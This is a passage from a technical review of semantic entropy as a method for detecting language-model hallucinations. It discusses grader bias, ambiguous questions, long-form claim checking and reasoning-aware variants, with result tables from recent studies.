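Most of this evidence is in English, and DeBERTa learned entailment from English sentence pairs. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy and two other detectors on four language models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On simple factual questions, the models were about half to two thirds less accurate in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than in English. The detectors' performance usually fell much less. On questions about capitals, the gap in the models' accuracy was roughly four to five times the gap in semantic entropy's AUROC.

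That ratio makes the detectors look more robust than they are. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so a detector that starts at 0.8 is guessing after losing 0.3, whereas accuracy can fall to zero. Datta and colleagues also clustered answers by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), using a multilingual model, so the experiment did not test entailment models. Their results suggest that wrong answers still vary in Bengali or Urdu, but not that an entailment model could recognise which of them agree.

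### Using language models to check language models

Karin Verspoor warned in "Fighting fire with fire", a 2024 commentary in *Nature*, that using one language model to generate answers, another to compare them and a third to grade the result may add new errors instead of controlling the existing ones.

Farquhar and colleagues reply in the blog post that deciding whether two answers agree is usually much easier than answering the question. A model can see that Naples and Rome are different cities without knowing which is Italy's capital. This is a fairly good answer to the charge of circularity, but it works less well for technical subjects, such as the encephalitis question, where recognising a difference takes some of the same knowledge as answering.

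### How researchers decide which answers are right

The grader creates a separate problem because every published AUROC depends on it, even though it plays no part in calculating semantic entropy. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, exceeded 0.3. This rule can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. The correct sentence "Fado is the national music of Portugal" scores only 0.25 against the reference "Portugal", because six of its seven words are not in the reference. The wrong answer "Thomas Jefferson" scores 0.5 and is accepted when the reference is "Thomas Edison".

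The word-overlap rule was adequate for the short answers in that study, where it agreed with human graders on 96% of 200 TriviaQA answers and 89% of 200 CoQA answers. When the team required an exact match on TriviaQA instead, the model's measured accuracy fell from 50.6% to 39.4%, but semantic entropy's AUROC stayed at 0.83. On CoQA, where answers are longer, requiring an exact match lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.67. Word overlap fails for full sentences, so the *Nature* study used GPT-4 as the grader and checked its grades against human ones.

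Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a poor grader matters most when its errors correlate with a detector's score, because they then make that detector look better or worse than it is. Answer length can create this correlation, since word overlap penalises long answers and some detectors rate long answers as uncertain. Random grading errors add noise and tend to pull every method's result towards 0.5, without favouring any of them. Across four models and four question sets, changing only the grader changed the ranking of the detectors.

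Language models agreed most closely with human graders in that study, but Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model to grade answers and measure uncertainty could inflate the result. The main *Nature* experiment used different models for clustering and grading, but both came from the same developer and may make some of the same mistakes.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports results for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three question sets when GPT-4o-mini replaced word overlap as the grader. The table gives the mean AUROC under each grader.

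| Method | Mistral: word overlap → GPT-4o-mini | Llama: word overlap → GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 → 0.712 | 0.751 → 0.760 |
| EigenScore (how much internal states vary between samples) | 0.817 → 0.656 | 0.763 → 0.686 |
| Perplexity (token probabilities of one answer) | 0.737 → 0.570 | 0.715 → 0.725 |
| Entropy over wordings, corrected for length | 0.679 → 0.633 | 0.547 → 0.617 |

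Semantic entropy performed worse on Mistral than before, but it moved from behind EigenScore to first place on both models. The new grader counted refusals as wrong answers, which may have hurt semantic entropy's results slightly, because a model that refuses every time is perfectly consistent and so has low semantic entropy.

The result is less favourable when the extra computation is counted. When the prompt included five example answers, perplexity on Llama reached 0.784 from a single generation, while semantic entropy reached 0.773 from ten. On Mistral, semantic entropy kept a clear lead, 0.732 to 0.645. Whether the extra samples are worth generating therefore depends on the model and the prompt, and users can find out only by testing both methods on their own setup.

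*The Illusion of Progress* also reports that simple statistics about answer length can rival semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues found that length did well when answers were graded by word overlap but came last when language models graded them. The two studies measured length differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Inconsistent grading is still common. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty methods, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out that papers often don't state their standard of correctness, even though researchers compare the results. If one paper reports an AUROC of 0.79 and another reports 0.71, the difference may be due as much to the graders as to the detectors.

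## Ambiguous questions and long answers

Semantic entropy treats differences in meaning among a model's answers as a sign that the model lacks knowledge, even when the answers differ because the question has more than one right answer. This problem would remain even if the entailment model made no mistakes.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data. More information or better training can reduce only the epistemic part.

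*Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who played Spiderman?" Suppose a model answers Tobey Maguire half the time and Andrew Garfield the other half. Both actors have played the part, but the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats.

Now suppose the user asks who played Spider-Man in the 2002 film, and the model splits its answers in the same way. Only Maguire is right, so the model is guessing, but the score is still 0.69.

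The difference matters because the two cases call for different responses. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?* that a system that lacks knowledge should look the answer up or decline to answer. If the question has several right answers, the system can offer more than one, and if the question is unclear, it should ask what the user means.

### Why the method needs a single right answer

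Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically when a spread of answers does indicate ignorance. They compare the model's distribution over meanings, p, with the true distribution of answers, p*, and divide the total uncertainty into two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side is the cross-entropy. The aleatoric part, H(p*), is the entropy of the true answers. The epistemic part, KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* log(p*/p), measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

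If a question has only one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part is just −log of the probability that the model gives to that answer. High entropy then guarantees ignorance, because it means that no answer has a high probability, and so neither does the right one. Low entropy guarantees less. It means that one answer dominates, and that answer could be wrong. But a model with a low average error can't be confidently wrong very often, so low entropy usually goes with knowledge. (Self-consistent errors are the exceptions that this allows.)

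Both results fail when a question can have several right answers. For any model distribution p, the true distribution might be identical to p, in which case the model has no epistemic uncertainty. Or the only right answer might be the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With K possible answers, that probability is at most 1/K, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least log K. No quantity calculated from p alone can distinguish these cases, and drawing more samples only improves the estimate of p.

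To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took two existing sets of questions with multiple answers and estimated each answer's probability from how often the corresponding fact appears in English Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The resulting sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

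The table shows the range of scores for six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The score is the chance that a method gives the higher value to whichever of two questions has more epistemic uncertainty. As with the AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | AmbigQA\* | MAQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
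| Probes on internal activations | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.56–0.65 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

Semantic entropy performed close to chance on MAQA\* and only somewhat better on AmbigQA\*, but so did competing methods. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the methods did worse than chance.

The mathematical argument is convincing, but the experiment uses a standard that many users would not share. For the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the Wikipedia counts give heat 0.35, fuel 0.36 and oxygen 0.29. A model that answers oxygen 98% of the time, and heat and fuel 1% each, is always right, and its semantic entropy is only 0.11 nats. But its epistemic uncertainty by this definition is about 2.18 nats, because its answers don't match the frequencies in Wikipedia. Someone who only wants a correct answer would prefer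 the low score. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach such frequencies, even with unlimited data.

Goloburda and colleagues instead tested whether uncertainty scores predict wrong answers, and found a milder problem. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one with a crucial detail removed. They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if the method ranks the answers perfectly. The results for semantic entropy follow.

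| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.529 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.432 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.391 |

Questions with several right answers clearly hurt semantic entropy's performance only with Gemma. Ambiguous questions lowered the score for all three models, but not because they produced too many false alarms. The only acceptable response to an ambiguous question was to ask for clarification or decline, and the models asked in at most 3.5% of cases, so nearly all their responses counted as errors. Often a model interpreted the question one way and gave the same answer each time, which kept the entropy low. The prompt told the models to answer in one sentence and provide only the answer, which makes it less surprising that they rarely asked for clarification.

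### Asking the user and comparing the answers

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, who introduced semantic entropy, had already proposed a remedy for ambiguous questions. In *CLAM* (2022), they prompted a model with a few examples to classify whether a question was ambiguous. If it was, the model asked the user a clarifying question and used the reply to answer the original question.

They tested this on 200 pairs of trivia questions, making one of each pair ambiguous by removing a name or detail. "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" Another language model, which could see the original question, played the user. A right answer counted as 1, or 0.8 if the model had asked for clarification unnecessarily. With a version of GPT-3, the method raised the score from 34% to 54%. Always asking for clarification scored 48%, and instructing the model to ask when a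 question was unclear scored 37.5%.

These models are old, and the ambiguities are artificially simple. Li and colleagues report that the language models they tested, including ChatGPT with worked examples, still had difficulty recognising ambiguous questions. They got better results by having a model rewrite each question 20 times and measuring how much the versions differed in meaning. This applies the idea behind semantic entropy to the question instead of the answers.

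Clarification also can't help when the question is clear but has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues give the example of asking which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, when several drugs are plausible. A user who explains exactly what they mean may still get a different valid answer each time.

A system could instead check whether the different answers can all be true. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027) do this with an entailment model in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*. If a specific answer entails a more general one, their method adds the general answer's probability to that of the specific one. It then calculates the entropy of the most specific answers and multiplies it by up to two, depending on how many of them contradict each other. In the BSkyB example, where the answers were "1998" and "1 October 1998", this would reduce the entropy from 0.64 to zero.

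The method would also separate the two Spider-Man cases, in principle. Maguire and Garfield can both have played Spider-Man, so the score for the general question stays at 0.69, but only one of them can have played him in the 2002 film, so the score for that question doubles to 1.39. The method uses what the answers mean as well as how probable they are, so this is consistent with the result of Tomov and colleagues. But a question with four equally likely right answers would also score 1.39, and an entailment model might wrongly treat any two different names as a contradiction. Dong and colleagues do not claim to handle ambiguous questions. They report AUROC improvements of up to 7.1% over semantic entropy, with the largest gains on questions whose answers are logically related.

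### Splitting a paragraph into claims

Long answers cause a different problem, because a paragraph has no single meaning to compare. Two biographies of the same person may agree on the birthplace, disagree on the year and each mention a job that the other omits. Neither entails the other, so the method puts them in different clusters, as it would almost any two paragraphs. If ten paragraphs fall into ten clusters, their discrete semantic entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, whether or not they conflict.

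Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentence might describe the person's family where the old one described their profession. In that case, the model is uncertain about which fact to mention next, but it may still be certain of the facts themselves.

Their solution turns the paragraph back into short questions. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The method then calculates the discrete semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions. Including the claim helps detect when the model has misunderstood the question. If more than half the answers to a question are refusals, such as "unknown",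 the method gives that question the maximum entropy.

With four items to cluster, a question can score from 0 to ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Suppose a claim says a novelist won a certain prize in 1987. If only one of the six questions asks about the year and the model answers the others consistently, the claim's average score is at most 1.39/6 ≈ 0.23, so an invented year could go unnoticed. Farquhar and colleagues say that the questions are not always well targeted and sometimes miss obvious aspects of a claim. They call writing the questions the main source of errors in the procedure.

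The researchers tested the method on FactualBio, which contains 21 biographies that GPT-4 wrote of people who have a Wikipedia page but little other detailed coverage. They judged 45 of the 150 claims in the biographies to be false. Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) that also showed GPT-4 the new answers. It also improved accuracy more when the system discarded only a few of the most suspect claims, but P(True) was narrowly ahead once the system had discarded 20% of all claims.

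The test has only 45 false claims and 105 true ones, so the standard error of an AUROC around 0.75 is nearly 0.05 even if the claims are independent, and claims from the same biography may not be. Using little-known people also suits the method, since errors about obscure facts are more likely to vary.

The procedure needs 18 sampled answers per claim. The biographies averaged about seven claims each, so checking one biography takes about 130 answers, plus the requests to split the text, write the questions and compare the answers. Each answer is only a few words long, but the model has to process the preceding text every time. This much computation may be acceptable for a medical summary, but it is hard to justify for every paragraph a chatbot writes.

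One approach that requires less computation is to check individual entities, such as names, instead of whole claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) develops probes for this and uses semantic entropy as one of the baselines. The probes don't require generating extra answers, but somebody has to label examples to train them. Checking entities can also miss false statements about real people and places.

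### Longer sentences and degrees of similarity

Semantic entropy can run into problems with answers much shorter than a paragraph. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that longer answers tended to fall into more clusters. As the number of clusters approaches the number of answers, discrete semantic entropy approaches its maximum for every question, so it stops distinguishing between questions. Clustering is also all or nothing, so two answers that differ in a small detail count as just as different as two that have nothing in common.

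Their alternative replaces clusters with degrees of similarity. For n answers, the score is

−(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

where f is the similarity of two answers and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. An answer with close neighbours lowers the score, and an isolated answer raises it. If f takes one fixed value within a cluster and minus infinity between clusters, the formula gives discrete semantic entropy, so the original method is a special case.

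Nguyen and colleagues compared standard semantic entropy with a version of this score that also uses token probabilities. Averaged over five question sets, the version with token probabilities raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.80 to 0.84 for Phi-3-mini. For Llama 2 7B, whose answers were shorter, the gain was only 0.02. On one-sentence summaries and email subject lines by Phi-3-mini, the PRR rose from 0.36 to 0.65, and on translations it rose from 0.70 to 0.75.

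The "longer" answers to questions averaged only four or five words, and the team did not test paragraphs. The similarity measure that worked best, ROUGE-L, counts overlapping words, and the graders also judged answers by word overlap or a related text-similarity score. Santilli and colleagues warned that a detector can look better than it is when it shares a bias with the grader, so the large gain on summaries needs confirmation from human graders or a language model.

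### Errors in the reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and errors in that reasoning can go unnoticed. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small reasoning model is asked which city is home to the headquarters of a company founded by Robert Smith. Three of its four answers are New York, which gives a moderate semantic entropy of 0.56 nats. But the reasoning behind those three answers names different companies, including Smith Barney and the advertising firm Ogilvy. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since many companies have their headquarters in New York.

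A method called RACE first reduces each chain of reasoning to its essential steps, then combines four signals: whether the chains contradict each other, how much the final answers vary, how well the main chain predicts the sampled answers, and how much of the original reasoning mentions things missing from the shortened version. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.56 for six reasoning models, while RACE scored 0.78 to 0.81. For a standard model that answered directly, semantic entropy scored 0.70.

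Wang and colleagues' results suggest that neglecting the reasoning is a minor cause of existing methods' weakness, although they attribute the weakness to it. They also tested SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that uses only the final answers and groups them by embedding similarity. Its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.78 on the six models, so it closed most of the gap without using the reasoning. Adding the reasoning improved the AUROC by a further 0.03 to 0.04. The larger problem was probably how standard semantic entropy clusters or weights these models' answers, which is easier to fix than errors hidden in the reasoning.
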